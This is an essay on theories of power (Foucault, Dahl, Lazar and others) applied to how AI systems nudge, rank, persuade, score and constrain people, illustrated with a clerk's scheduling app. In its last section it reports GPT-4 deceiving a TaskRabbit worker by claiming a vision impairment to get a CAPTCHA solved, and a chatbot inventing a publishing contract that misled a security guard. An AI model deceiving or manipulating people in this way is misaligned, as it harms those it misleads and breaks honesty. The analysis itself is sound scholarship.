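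When a teacher gives a pupil a low grade, the grade does little harm by itself, but the pupil's parents, universities and employers may act on it. Wartenberg calls such third parties "peripheral agents". If universities stopped looking at grades, the teacher would lose much of her power over the pupil, even if nothing in the classroom changed.

The teacher's power is nevertheless real. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) discusses the political theorist Jeffrey Isaac, who traces this power to the lasting relation between teachers and students. A teacher who cannot control an unruly class still has the capacity to direct lessons, just as a soluble tablet is soluble even when it is dry.

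Some dispositions of this kind are easily lost. Menge imagines a boss who gets her staff to work late because they fear dismissal. The personnel, computing and security departments carry out her dismissals only because they are fond of her and cannot bear to see her sad. Menge grants that she can affect what her staff do, but she would lose this ability if she became less lovable. We can learn almost nothing about other bosses from her case.

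Menge makes the stronger claim that the armed robber who gets a wallet only because nobody happens to interrupt her has no social power, even though she can hurt her victim. Her gun is loaded, she is a good shot and she is willing to fire, but Menge argues that she would have social power only if other people backed her or tolerated what she did, as they might if her gang ran the street.

He finds the same idea in Thomas Hobbes. Without a state, someone who overpowers a neighbour cannot stop others from later overpowering him. Even a king can enforce his commands only while most people don't challenge him and some help him.

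Menge is right that a gun alone gives no lasting power. But the robber does make her victim hand over the wallet, so she seems to have power over him for that minute. Lukes describes the difference more simply, by separating what someone can do in the present circumstances from what they can do across a range of possible ones. The robber has power in an empty street, while the gang leader also has it on a busy Saturday.

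In *Fictional Expectations and the Ontology of Power*, Menge identifies a tension between the claim that other people's support constitutes power and the claim that power is a robust capacity to prevail in conflict. For example, if the manager depends on the payroll office, he may lose its support in a strike, just when he needs it.

The manager probably keeps his power because the people he depends on act on what they expect one another to do. A payroll officer who thinks that everyone else will obey him has good reason to obey too, since she could lose her job if she refused alone. His power can therefore survive one refusal or three, but collapse when thirty people refuse on the same morning. Menge adds that beliefs about power help create what they seem to describe, much as the clerks' belief that nobody ever gets the roster changed helps keep it unchanged.

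Foucault's dislike of describing power as a possession makes practical sense, because clerks who think of power as something the manager has may not notice how much of it comes from them.

### What a theorist of dispositions can accept

Someone who thinks of power as a disposition can agree that it is not a substance, just as salt's solubility is not an extra ingredient in the salt. Few of the writers discussed here would follow Bertrand Russell, who thought that power was the fundamental concept of social science as energy is of physics. Dahl was sceptical that a word must name some "Thing" just because it is so common. Morriss holds that the abilities to lift fifty pounds, read, speak German and get other people to do things have too little in common for a general theory. In his 2018 article, Menge considers force, resources and collective acceptance as possible foundations for social power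 and concludes that none of them works across a wide enough range of cases. Even Lukes, who thinks there is a single general concept of power, means by it only the ability to make, receive or resist change.

Foucault's claim that power is not a possession is partly right. People who have power cannot always sell it or give it away, as Mill discovered, and they can lose it through decisions made elsewhere. But a person can have something without owning it. The manager has power over the clerk in roughly the way he has a credit rating, which is his and not hers even though it depends on what banks are willing to do. The relays and supports that Foucault described in 1973 explain why the asylum doctor had power, but they do not show that he had none or that his patients had as much.

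Anyone who thinks power is a disposition, an ability someone can have without using it, has to reject Foucault's claim that power exists only in action. Suppose a firm appointed a new manager this morning and has not yet told one of its clerks. He has done nothing to her, but he could dismiss her by noon. If he has no power until he writes the dismissal letter, it is hard to explain why his letter would end her employment when the same letter from the postman would not.

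Foucault's defenders could point out that French has two words for power. Lukes notes that *pouvoir*, the one Foucault used, tends to mean its exercise, while *puissance* normally means the capacity. Morriss concludes that people think Foucault has something to say about power only because of a lax translation. Lukes calls this conclusion surprisingly obtuse, since Foucault wrote at length about how people come to comply. But the distinction does make the 1982 sentence less startling. If the sentence means only that nobody exercises power without doing something, Morriss need not object, and Foucault has given no reason to deny that people have powers they are not using.

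They could also say that power is already in action before the new manager does anything, because the firm has given the clerk a contract and dismissed people in the past. Foucault does say that power works within a field of possibilities and upon permanent structures. But if those earlier actions count, power is in action even at night and on Sundays, which is little different from saying that the manager always has it.

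Foucault's own work depends on the idea that power can exist without being exercised. He called a relation domination when the weaker party could hardly reverse it, which depends on what would happen if she tried. *Discipline and Punish* also describes the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell without being seen. Foucault wrote that the perfection of such power "should tend to render its actual exercise unnecessary". The prisoners behave because a guard could be watching, even if the tower is empty.

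## How AI systems arrange people's choices

A roster with a default finish of seven o'clock is a nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge makes one option more likely by changing how it is presented, without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much, so docking the clerk's pay is not a nudge. Software can nudge too, and unlike a paper roster on a wall, it can show each clerk a different roster, rearrange it overnight based on what she did the day before, or block her from changing it.

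### How much ordinary nudges achieve

Researchers often measure the effect of a nudge with a statistic called Cohen's *d*:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. Suppose the times when clerks at a large firm go home have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. A nudge with a *d* of 0.43 would keep the average clerk there about 17 minutes longer, and one with a *d* of 0.04 would keep her less than two minutes longer.

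Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04.

The gap comes from a correction for unpublished studies. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its effect looks large. If researchers publish only the small studies that reach it, the published average will be too high. Mertens et al. found a moderate bias of this kind but mostly left it out of their later analyses. Maier et al. averaged over many statistical models of the bias, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best.

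After the correction, nudges that only give people information had an average effect of zero, and reminders and similar help had an effect of 0.01. The evidence on changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, was inconclusive, with an average effect of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

The reanalysis's title slightly overstates its results. For all nudges together, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as some effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, and the data fitted some effect about three times as well as zero.

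Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a different objection, that some nudges can work well even if the average effect is near zero. About 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies a large number of unpublished negative results. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. The model that Maier and colleagues used implies an average of 0.26 among effects in the intended direction.

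That last figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because averaging only the successes gives a positive number, and a manager choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether it will succeed. The point about variation is sound, though. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in every group of studies except those on finance. Some of the variation has mundane causes. The largest effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all had the same score for how much of the main course they had eaten, which made the standard deviation tiny. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. It is also doubtful that this was a nudge, since the cafeteria changed the food itself rather than how it was presented.

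More recent work has not settled the argument. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, describe a synthesis of fourteen earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost nothing after a correction for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied the method of Maier's team to 144 estimates of how much information, appeals, nudges and similar measures change household behaviour. They also found an average effect of zero, although the evidence became inconclusive when they left out the models that rely on differences between small and large studies.

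The most useful practical figure may come from trials by two government nudge units, which changed what people did by 1.4 percentage points on average, according to Conti and colleagues, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. The units' average effect is an M of 0.014 on Dahl's measure of power. Conti and colleagues also report that nudges work about as well when people know about them, but that their effect depends on whether people already wanted the option. If so, a default of seven o'clock would mainly keep clerks who did not much mind staying.

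### Hypernudges and data profiles

In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that nudges driven by large amounts of data can be especially powerful. These "hypernudges", as she called them, are personalized and continuously updated, whereas a paper roster or a cafeteria display is the same for everyone until somebody changes it. The software collects data about a person, predicts which arrangement of choices will get the response its operator wants, shows that person the arrangement and records what they do. Their response changes what they see next and improves the predictions about everyone else.

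Suppose the clerk's firm replaces the roster with a scheduling app. After a few months, the app has recorded that she tends to accept a late shift if the request arrives on a Monday or mentions a colleague who would otherwise have to stay. It starts sending her requests on Mondays that mention such a colleague. It sends her neighbour, who is more likely to accept for extra pay, a note about overtime. Neither sees the other's screen, so they no longer have a shared roster to complain about together.

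An experiment on political argument suggests that the personalised part of Yeung's idea may matter less than people fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. In some conversations the model had personal information, such as the person's initial opinion and reasons, or their age, gender and politics. This information made the model 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

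Choosing each reply based on the conversation so far worked rather better. The team trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, then used the most promising of at least twelve replies at every turn. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points.

A few questionnaire answers give much less information about a person than the months of recorded behaviour Yeung had in mind. The result is evidence against the idea that knowing someone's age and party makes a chatbot very persuasive, but it is weak evidence about an app that has recorded which requests a clerk accepts.

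In a 2013 article on what they called *algorithmic governmentality*, the philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns argued that government by data bypasses people's capacity to reflect. It starts from small pieces of behaviour that mean little by themselves, such as a click or the time of a purchase. Software finds correlations among these pieces across millions of people and builds profiles, then acts on whoever fits a profile by showing an advert, raising a price or sending an alert. Nobody has to ask these people what they want or why they acted as they did, and they may never learn which profile they fitted. By contrast, the pastor in Foucault's account had to know what went on in people's minds, and even the prisoner under surveillance knew what the guards expected of him.

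Rouvroy and Berns are right about how software makes profiles, but that does not mean the software bypasses the person when it uses those profiles. The request about a colleague works only if the clerk reads it, feels something about the colleague and agrees to stay. She need not think about why the request came on a Monday, but she still acts, and she could have refused. In his 1979 lectures, Foucault had already identified a way of governing that took little interest in people's inner lives. The claim that software bypasses the person fits better when the software acts and the person has nothing to respond to, as when a lender's system rejects an application before anyone has read it.

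In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the *means* of governing from its *modality*. The means is the technology or practice that someone uses, such as a law, an algorithm or a parent's order. The modality is how it works on people, for instance by nudging, coercing, forcing or pre-empting them. The clerk's app is a single means, but its owner can use it in several modalities. Whether an algorithm exercises power or force therefore has to be judged feature by feature, according to what each feature changes and what the person can still do.

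### Adding and removing options

A clerk's scheduling app offers finishing times of six and seven. The staff handbook still allows five, but the app doesn't show it. She can ask to finish at five or simply leave, so the firm has made finishing early harder but hasn't prevented it. Software can also add options, such as a button for swapping shifts, which used to take three phone calls.

Social media feeds constantly add and remove options. On X, formerly Twitter, the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts, hides some that the user would have seen and reorders the rest. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

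The clearest results come from about 1,200 people who had been using X's chronological feed. The researchers moved some of them to the algorithmic feed, which changed their conduct in small ways. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely than the rest to say they had cut down their use of X. They were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7 per cent against 8.0 per cent), based on the public follow lists of the 556 people who had shared their account names.

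They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led them to follow certain accounts, which they kept following afterwards. If so, the options the algorithm added remained after it was switched off. This is power in Foucault's sense, whoever is responsible for it, because the feed showed people accounts and made them easier to follow, but the users chose to follow them. Stopping an influence may therefore not undo it. The clerk who has spent a year swapping shifts with one colleague will probably continue if the firm removes the button.

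The experiment cannot separate the effect of adding posts from the effect of ordering them, because X's algorithmic feed does both at once.

### Ranking and defaults

Ranking keeps every option available but changes how much effort each one takes to reach. If an app lists seven o'clock first and five o'clock at the bottom, below a line marked "other", a clerk can still choose five o'clock but has to scroll to find it.

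In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested ranking on X in the summer before the 2024 American election. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model. The model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four of them. For some participants, the extension then moved flagged posts far down the feed. For others, it inserted extra flagged posts, which strictly speaking adds options. Control groups saw their usual feeds. The changes lasted a week.

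Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But the uncertainty is wide, and the true change in the first group could be close to zero or as large as four degrees. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were reading, but not in the survey after the experiment.

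The researchers found no significant differences in how often participants opened X, how long they stayed, or how often they posted, replied, shared or liked. The first group did see 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than its controls, but that figure mostly measures what the extension did rather than what participants did.

About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Rouvroy and Berns worry about cases like this. But anyone who kept scrolling could still reach the posts, so by Foucault's criteria the ranking was a mild exercise of power that made some posts easier to read and others harder. A person who doesn't know that someone has reordered the list is still free in his sense, although she has no particular reason to scroll.

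A default goes further than a ranking because it takes effect if the person does nothing. The algorithmic feed was X's default in 2023, and 76 per cent of the participants in Gauthier's experiment were using it when they joined. We can't tell from this how many would have chosen it. Conti and colleagues report an average effect size (*d*) of 0.40 for nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, and 0.23 for those that give information, but the difference could be due to chance. One practical advantage of defaults over reminders and appeals is that nobody has to keep repeating them.

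### Suggesting words

Suppose the clerk starts writing to her manager to ask if she can finish work earlier. After she types "I would like to", the software suggests "help out where I can" in grey letters. She can ignore the suggestion, delete it or press a key to accept it. The software hasn't removed any of her options, and typing her own words takes no more effort than before.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested suggestions of this kind in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about social issues, some with an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant expressed opinions closer to that side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the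 shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who had accepted none of the suggestions.

Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice any change in their own views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task, "and nothing helped".

The survey measured a change in attitude straight after a writing task, so it cannot show whether people went on to vote, give or argue differently.

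The words an AI suggests to a writer can also influence the people who read them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI help and described the writers. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. Many writers objected to these changes when they learned of them, but still preferred the version with AI help. When the researchers trained a system to reduce the distortions that writers minded, writers accepted its text less often.

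The clerk's manager may therefore read a firmer, more confident request than she intended, which could help her or annoy him. Either way, the assistant has affected what he does next as well as what she wrote.

Suggesting words to the clerk as she writes is communication with effects of power, because the suggested phrase changes what comes to mind as she composes her own. Foucault was also interested in how people come to regard an identity or a belief as theirs, and suggested wording is closer to this than a ranking or a default is. The clerk sends the sentence under her own name, and a week later she may remember it as her opinion. By Foucault's minimal standard, she remains free. Schubert's more demanding standard, the ability to reflect on what has formed one's views, fits the case better, because the participants could have rejected every phrase but apparently still did not notice how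 the phrases affected them.

### Giving advice

The clerk might instead ask a chatbot whether it is reasonable to go home at five. Its answer can change what she knows, what she expects her manager to do and how she weighs her evening against her job. She can still argue with the chatbot, ask someone else or end the conversation.

The strongest evidence comes from chatbots instructed to persuade, which is not quite the same as giving advice on request. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded people best when told to provide facts and evidence. These conversations moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. For one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were partly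 responding to false claims.

That study measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) then measured conduct among 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Participants talked for about seven minutes with either a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, such as one on nuclear disarmament, or a model that discussed something unrelated. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuading model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people who talked with the persuading model also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

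On Dahl's measure, 19.7 points is an M of about 0.2, roughly fourteen times the average for the government nudge units. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage, because the researchers paid people to have the conversation, whereas a government letter has to compete with other mail for attention. Signing a petition also takes very little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues say that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside an experiment.

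Changes in opinion and changes in conduct were almost unrelated. Across fifteen combinations of model and method in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. The effects on opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing came mostly from people who already had.

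This is awkward for the many studies that measure only opinions, but it fits Foucault's definition of power, which does not require anyone to change her mind. If someone already favoured disarmament and signs because a chatbot helped her plan when to do it, her conduct has changed but her opinion has not. The manager's remark about good colleagues might work the same way on a clerk who has always agreed with it but usually goes home.

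Warnings seem to help more with advice than with suggested words. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the usual view among economists. Telling people beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party reduced its effect by 28 per cent. Warnings may work better here because people can recognise a chatbot as a speaker and distrust it, while half a sentence in grey letters seems to come from nobody. The warnings also differed, and people may react more strongly to a hint that the chatbot favours the other party than to general advice to be careful.

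Advice over a longer period can lead people to do more than sign something. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, recounts the case of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised his poems for months. It then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where in his town to meet an agent and sign it. He prepared carefully, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversations and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

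The chatbot's statements changed the man's conduct without any threat, reward or default, by altering what he expected to gain by keeping the appointment. Advice, whether true or false, is therefore communication with effects of power, like a suggested phrase. He could have checked the contract at any time, but people who trust an adviser usually don't. One case is not evidence of how often advice changes conduct in this way.

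### Deciding who qualifies

Suppose the firm's app also scores every clerk's commitment by when her door card shows her leaving the building. Only clerks who score above 70 can apply for training. Nobody has asked the clerks to stay until seven. A clerk can still leave at five, but the app now counts that as a lack of commitment, and doing it ten times may keep her from being promoted two years later.

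Ji describes how such systems turn a hospital's estimate of need into a predicted cost, merit into a score, and an opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Someone has to choose what to predict and which data will represent it, and these choices determine much of the outcome before anyone applies. If the firm had measured commitment by how few invoices contained errors, a different set of clerks would have qualified.

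Computer scientists have worked on giving people *recourse*, which means telling a rejected applicant what she would have to change to get a different result. The clerk might learn that four more late evenings a month would take her to 71. Ji considers this an advance but objects that it starts too late, because it covers how to reach the target but not how leaving late became the target or whether she should want to reach it.

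Ji's larger argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about life-changing decisions that are hard to reverse. In *opting*, a person faces such a decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. In *converting*, pressure from others pushes her into new values. In *drifting*, circumstance or procedure settles her course without her ever facing the decision. Ji argues that AI systems can produce an *illusion of opting*. A student who picks a career from a ranked list feels that she has chosen, even though the ranking has already determined which futures look realistic. Having many options does not help if she has never had a chance to question how the system made the list.

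Ji's proposed remedy is to protect people's ability to form and revise their aims as well as pursue them. Ji proposes that systems that guide large decisions should make clear what nobody can predict, fit people's actual circumstances, and include a way to make amends when their guidance prevents someone from taking a better option. Ji thinks this matters most for poor people, who have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes.

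The distinction between opting and drifting captures something that Foucault's minimal freedom leaves out. A clerk who drifted into working late for ten years was still free in this minimal sense, because they could have acted otherwise each evening. Ji's paper argues that AI weakens people's capacity to choose, but this claim is speculative on the evidence the paper gives. Schools, examinations and careers offices were ranking young people's futures long before computers. To show that AI makes things worse, researchers would need to compare people who decided with it and people who decided without it, and find a way to measure whether they had faced the decision as their own.

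Setting categories for people is an exercise of power, and often a more serious one than ranking, because other institutions act on the result. In Wartenberg's example, a teacher has power over her pupil because universities read the grades she gives. A firm that scores a clerk has the same kind of power over her if other employers buy the score. The clerk can still change her conduct, complain or look for an employer who does not use the score. But if every employer within thirty miles uses it and none will hear an appeal, the score helps to keep her in what Foucault calls a state of domination.

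After a refusal, an AI system sometimes no longer acts through a person's choices to determine the outcome. For example, once the closing date has passed and an app has rejected an applicant, nothing she does will get her onto this year's course.

### Software that makes an act impossible

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for designs that control what people can do, as opposed to rules that tell them what they ought to do. In one of his examples, members of a golf club drive their carts where they shouldn't. The club can appeal to their consideration for others, put up cameras and threaten penalties, or fit the carts with equipment that stops them at the edge of the restricted area.

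Brownsword worries that when the third method, a cart that stops by itself, replaces the first two, members lose the chance to act well by their own choice. They can no longer keep off the flowerbeds out of respect for other people, which would deserve credit, or break the rule for a good reason, such as driving over the flowerbeds to reach a man having a heart attack.

Disabling an option in software is the hardest of these techniques to classify in Foucault's account. If an app greys out the box for a five o'clock finish, a clerk can still walk out of the building, which she could not do through a locked door. But she cannot record a five o'clock finish, however brave or ingenious she is. Many important acts, such as paying a bill, claiming a benefit or booking a doctor's appointment, may now consist of getting a computer system to register something, so the people who control the system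 can make those acts impossible without physically touching anyone.

Foucault's description of violence partly fits the grey box. The box closes off every possibility concerning the record, just as the lock closes off every possibility of leaving. But nobody has acted on the clerk's body or damaged anything that belongs to her, and calling the grey box violence would be as odd as calling the cancellation of her login violence. It is probably best to say that the firm has withdrawn an ability she used to have. With respect to the record, this is close to force, because her choice plays no part in the result.

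It still exercises power over everything else she might do. She may stop asking for early finishes, write her real hours in a notebook, or stay until seven to avoid falsifying the record. The golfers are in the same position. When a cart stops at the flowerbed, the equipment alone keeps the golfer out of it. By the following week, the members have learned where the carts stop and steer around those places.

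Small design details can therefore move a system across the line. If the grey box has a link beside it saying "ask your manager", the system works like the roster, and the clerk needs only patience and a little nerve to ask for a change. If the link leads to a chatbot that can explain the policy but has no authority to change anything, talking to it won't change the seven on the record.

Designs that people cannot get around score highest on Dahl's measure, M. If half the clerks used to record a finish before seven and the app now makes that impossible, M is 0.5, well above any value from the petition experiments with a chatbot. On Foucault's account, however, the firm exercises no power over what the clerks record, because the result no longer depends on anything they decide.

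## Whether an AI system can exercise power or be subject to it

The clerk's scheduling app prompts her to take late shifts on Mondays because she has usually accepted them. Nobody at the firm chose Mondays, and perhaps nobody knows about the pattern. The app still seems to exercise no power over her by Foucault's definitions, because he used the word only for relations between people. The app would then be an instrument, like a crane, and the firm would be exercising any power over the clerk.

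Under Foucault's definition, groups such as firms can exercise power, so the one exercising it need not be a human being. Whoever exercises power must act, while whoever is subject to it must have several ways of behaving open to them. A computer program might meet one requirement without meeting the other.

Whether an AI system can exercise power depends largely on what counts as acting. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and distinguishes several kinds and levels of it. The app may have a little agency in this sense, since it sends requests and people respond. But an alarm clock also affects the world, so a machine must meet further conditions before we can say it exercises power.

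### Lazar's account of power

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, starts from Dahl's definition of power and adds that A can change what B does through B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires.

In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob, who works for a rival firm, to give her its secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken, so that he can no longer stay silent safely. She can hack his computer so that it sends her his emails, which Lazar also counts as changing Bob's options. Or she can show him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society, which changes what he believes and wants. If she just breaks his arm, she also exercises power, because she makes his life worse.

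Foucault would count the threat and the evidence as power, but he would call the broken arm violence, and the hacked emails reach Alice whatever Bob decides. Lazar's account therefore covers more of what software does. Lazar counts it as power when a bank's system rejects a loan application or disables a leased car after a missed payment, even if the customer can do nothing in response.

Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one party can affect). Someone who could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent would have little power over any one voter, but might decide an evenly divided election. Software can increase all three. The chief executive of Northpointe, which made a program that predicts reoffending, could influence bail decisions in many American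 jurisdictions at once.

In these examples people exercise power by means of software. Lazar thinks that a system very likely has power itself if:

- it can substantially affect someone;
- it could do otherwise; and
- it is not under the effective control of another agent.

It need not be conscious or morally responsible. Lazar judged ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

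The rest of his chapter is less definite. He says that language models might escape their developers' effective control if they came to run much of our information and communication. But he also treats chatbots as instruments, saying that a chatbot's refusal to produce an image of a celebrity amounts to using the model to govern its users. These remarks are consistent if a company controls only some of what its chatbot does.

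### A rule, a ranking system and a chatbot

Suppose the app contains a single fixed rule that rejects any finish before seven. The rule substantially affects the clerk, but it always gives the same answer, and the personnel office can change it. Lazar would call the rule a tool and say that the clerk is subject to the people who set it. If the contractor who wrote the app went bankrupt and nobody could find the password, no one would control the rule. But it still could not do otherwise, so it would be more like an obstacle than something that exercises power over the clerk.

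A ranking system that learns from people's responses is harder to classify. Its effect on each person may be small, as in most of the results from X's feed, but it may reach millions of people. Lazar does not explain what it means for such a program to be able to do otherwise. One possible standard is that its output could differ even if everything else were exactly the same. Many ranking systems don't meet that standard, though philosophers dispute whether people do. A weaker standard requires only that a different input produce a different output, but then even a thermostat can do otherwise.

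It seems more useful to ask whether the system selects among alternatives based on their expected results. The clerk's app does this if it sends requests on Mondays because requests sent that day work, and would have switched to Thursdays if Thursdays had worked better.

"Effective control" also needs refining. The firm's ability to switch the app off or give it a different target does not show that the app has no power, just as a director's ability to dismiss the manager does not show that the manager has no power over the clerk. A better test is whether somebody else settles the particular result. The owner of a social network might order its feed to favour long videos without anybody deciding which video a given user will see. The owner then has power over the general direction of the feed, and the system has some power over the details.

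Chatbots can affect what people do, as the petition experiments showed. But the researchers had told the model what to get people to do, so they exercised most of the power.

A safety test of GPT-4 is a better case. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, recounts how the model had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reportedly turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker complied. Although the testers had set the task, the model produced the lie and could have told the truth instead. The lie changed what the worker believed and so what the worker did. This is action upon action, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it was an exercise of power only because no human composed the reply.

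The chatbot that promised a security guard in Guangdong a publishing contract is a less certain case of an AI exercising power. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company chose the story. But the invented contract had no obvious purpose, unlike GPT-4's lie, which served its assigned task. The chatbot sent the man to meet an agent who did not exist, which looks more like an accident than an attempt to direct him.

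### The people who set the constraints

Someone who regards AI as an instrument will look for the people who exercise power through it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) support this approach in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, which asks whether experts or the people affected should decide which values AI systems follow. One reason to let the public decide is that others might otherwise coerce people through the systems they use. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if a model's constraints do coerce its users, the primary coercer is whoever set the constraints, and the AI is only the means.

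One of their examples is an assistant whose constraints forbid it to buy meat. The developer may never deal with the customer or know that she exists. But coercion can be indirect, as when someone in an abusive relationship limits a partner's use of a bank account.

Whether the assistant's refusal to buy meat coerces the customer depends on her alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, the refusal coerces her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food would. She may be coerced if the assistant has become the standard way to shop and avoiding it is very hard.

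Steingrüber and Baum think more argument is needed to show that such coercion is possible even in principle. Those who want the public to set the constraints must also show that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic decision could justify it, and that experts could not prevent it. Experts might prevent it by making sure people can always choose among assistants with different values.

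Suppose the clerk's firm provides an AI assistant that refuses to draft complaints about working hours. If she can write the complaint herself, she loses twenty minutes. If the personnel department accepts only complaints submitted through the assistant, whoever set the constraint has stopped her from complaining. Telling her that the assistant has power over her would not help, because the assistant did not choose the constraint and cannot lift it.

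The instrument view works well for constraints that somebody chose, but less well for GPT-4's lie or the requests on Mondays. Its defenders can reply that developers are responsible for what their systems do. They often are, but people can be responsible for things they did not control, as a farmer is when his bull gets out and blocks the road. So saying that a system exercised power does not excuse its developer.

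*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems as actors. It argues that many decisions now come from or depend on systems "whose logic cannot be reduced to the will of any individual human". This may be true, but it does not show that the systems are actors. The accounts department's seven o'clock rule did not express any individual's will either, and nobody would say that the staff handbook has power over the clerk. To establish that a system is an actor, the paper would have to show that it selects among possible actions, as the scheduling app does.

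Lazar cares who or what has power because he thinks good results are not enough to justify using power. In his view, those who use it should also follow fair procedures and have the authority to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple adopted a design for contact-tracing apps that protected privacy but could not help manual contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if the companies had weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision belonged to public health authorities.

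He doubts that an AI system could ever have proper authority to govern people, however good its values. He concludes that we should prevent the deployment of all-powerful systems rather than try to make them reliably share our interests. On the instrument view, the question of authority would concern only the company.

### Whether machines belong in the definition

Ayala objects to Foucault's definition of power, arguing that excluding non-humans from power relations is itself an exercise of power. Foucault argued that ways of speaking exert power partly through the divisions they make. Ayala applies this to his own distinction between power over people and capacity over things.

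Ayala compares it with speciesism, the bias towards one's own species that the philosopher Peter Singer criticised in 1975. Critics of speciesism accept that humans differ from other animals but deny that this justifies treating animals worse. Ayala also points out that Foucault ended *The Order of Things* (1966) by suggesting that "man" might one day cease to be the centre of our thinking, but Foucault's later definition of power covers only human beings.

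The comparison with animals does not show that Foucault's definition exercises power over AI systems. Singer could object to how people treat animals because animals suffer. But leaving something out of power relations does nothing to it if, like a pebble, it cannot act. Ayala would therefore have to show that AI systems have possible actions which the definition restricts, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

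The definition could still affect people. If everyone calls a hiring system just a tool, a rejected applicant may not think to ask how it selects candidates.

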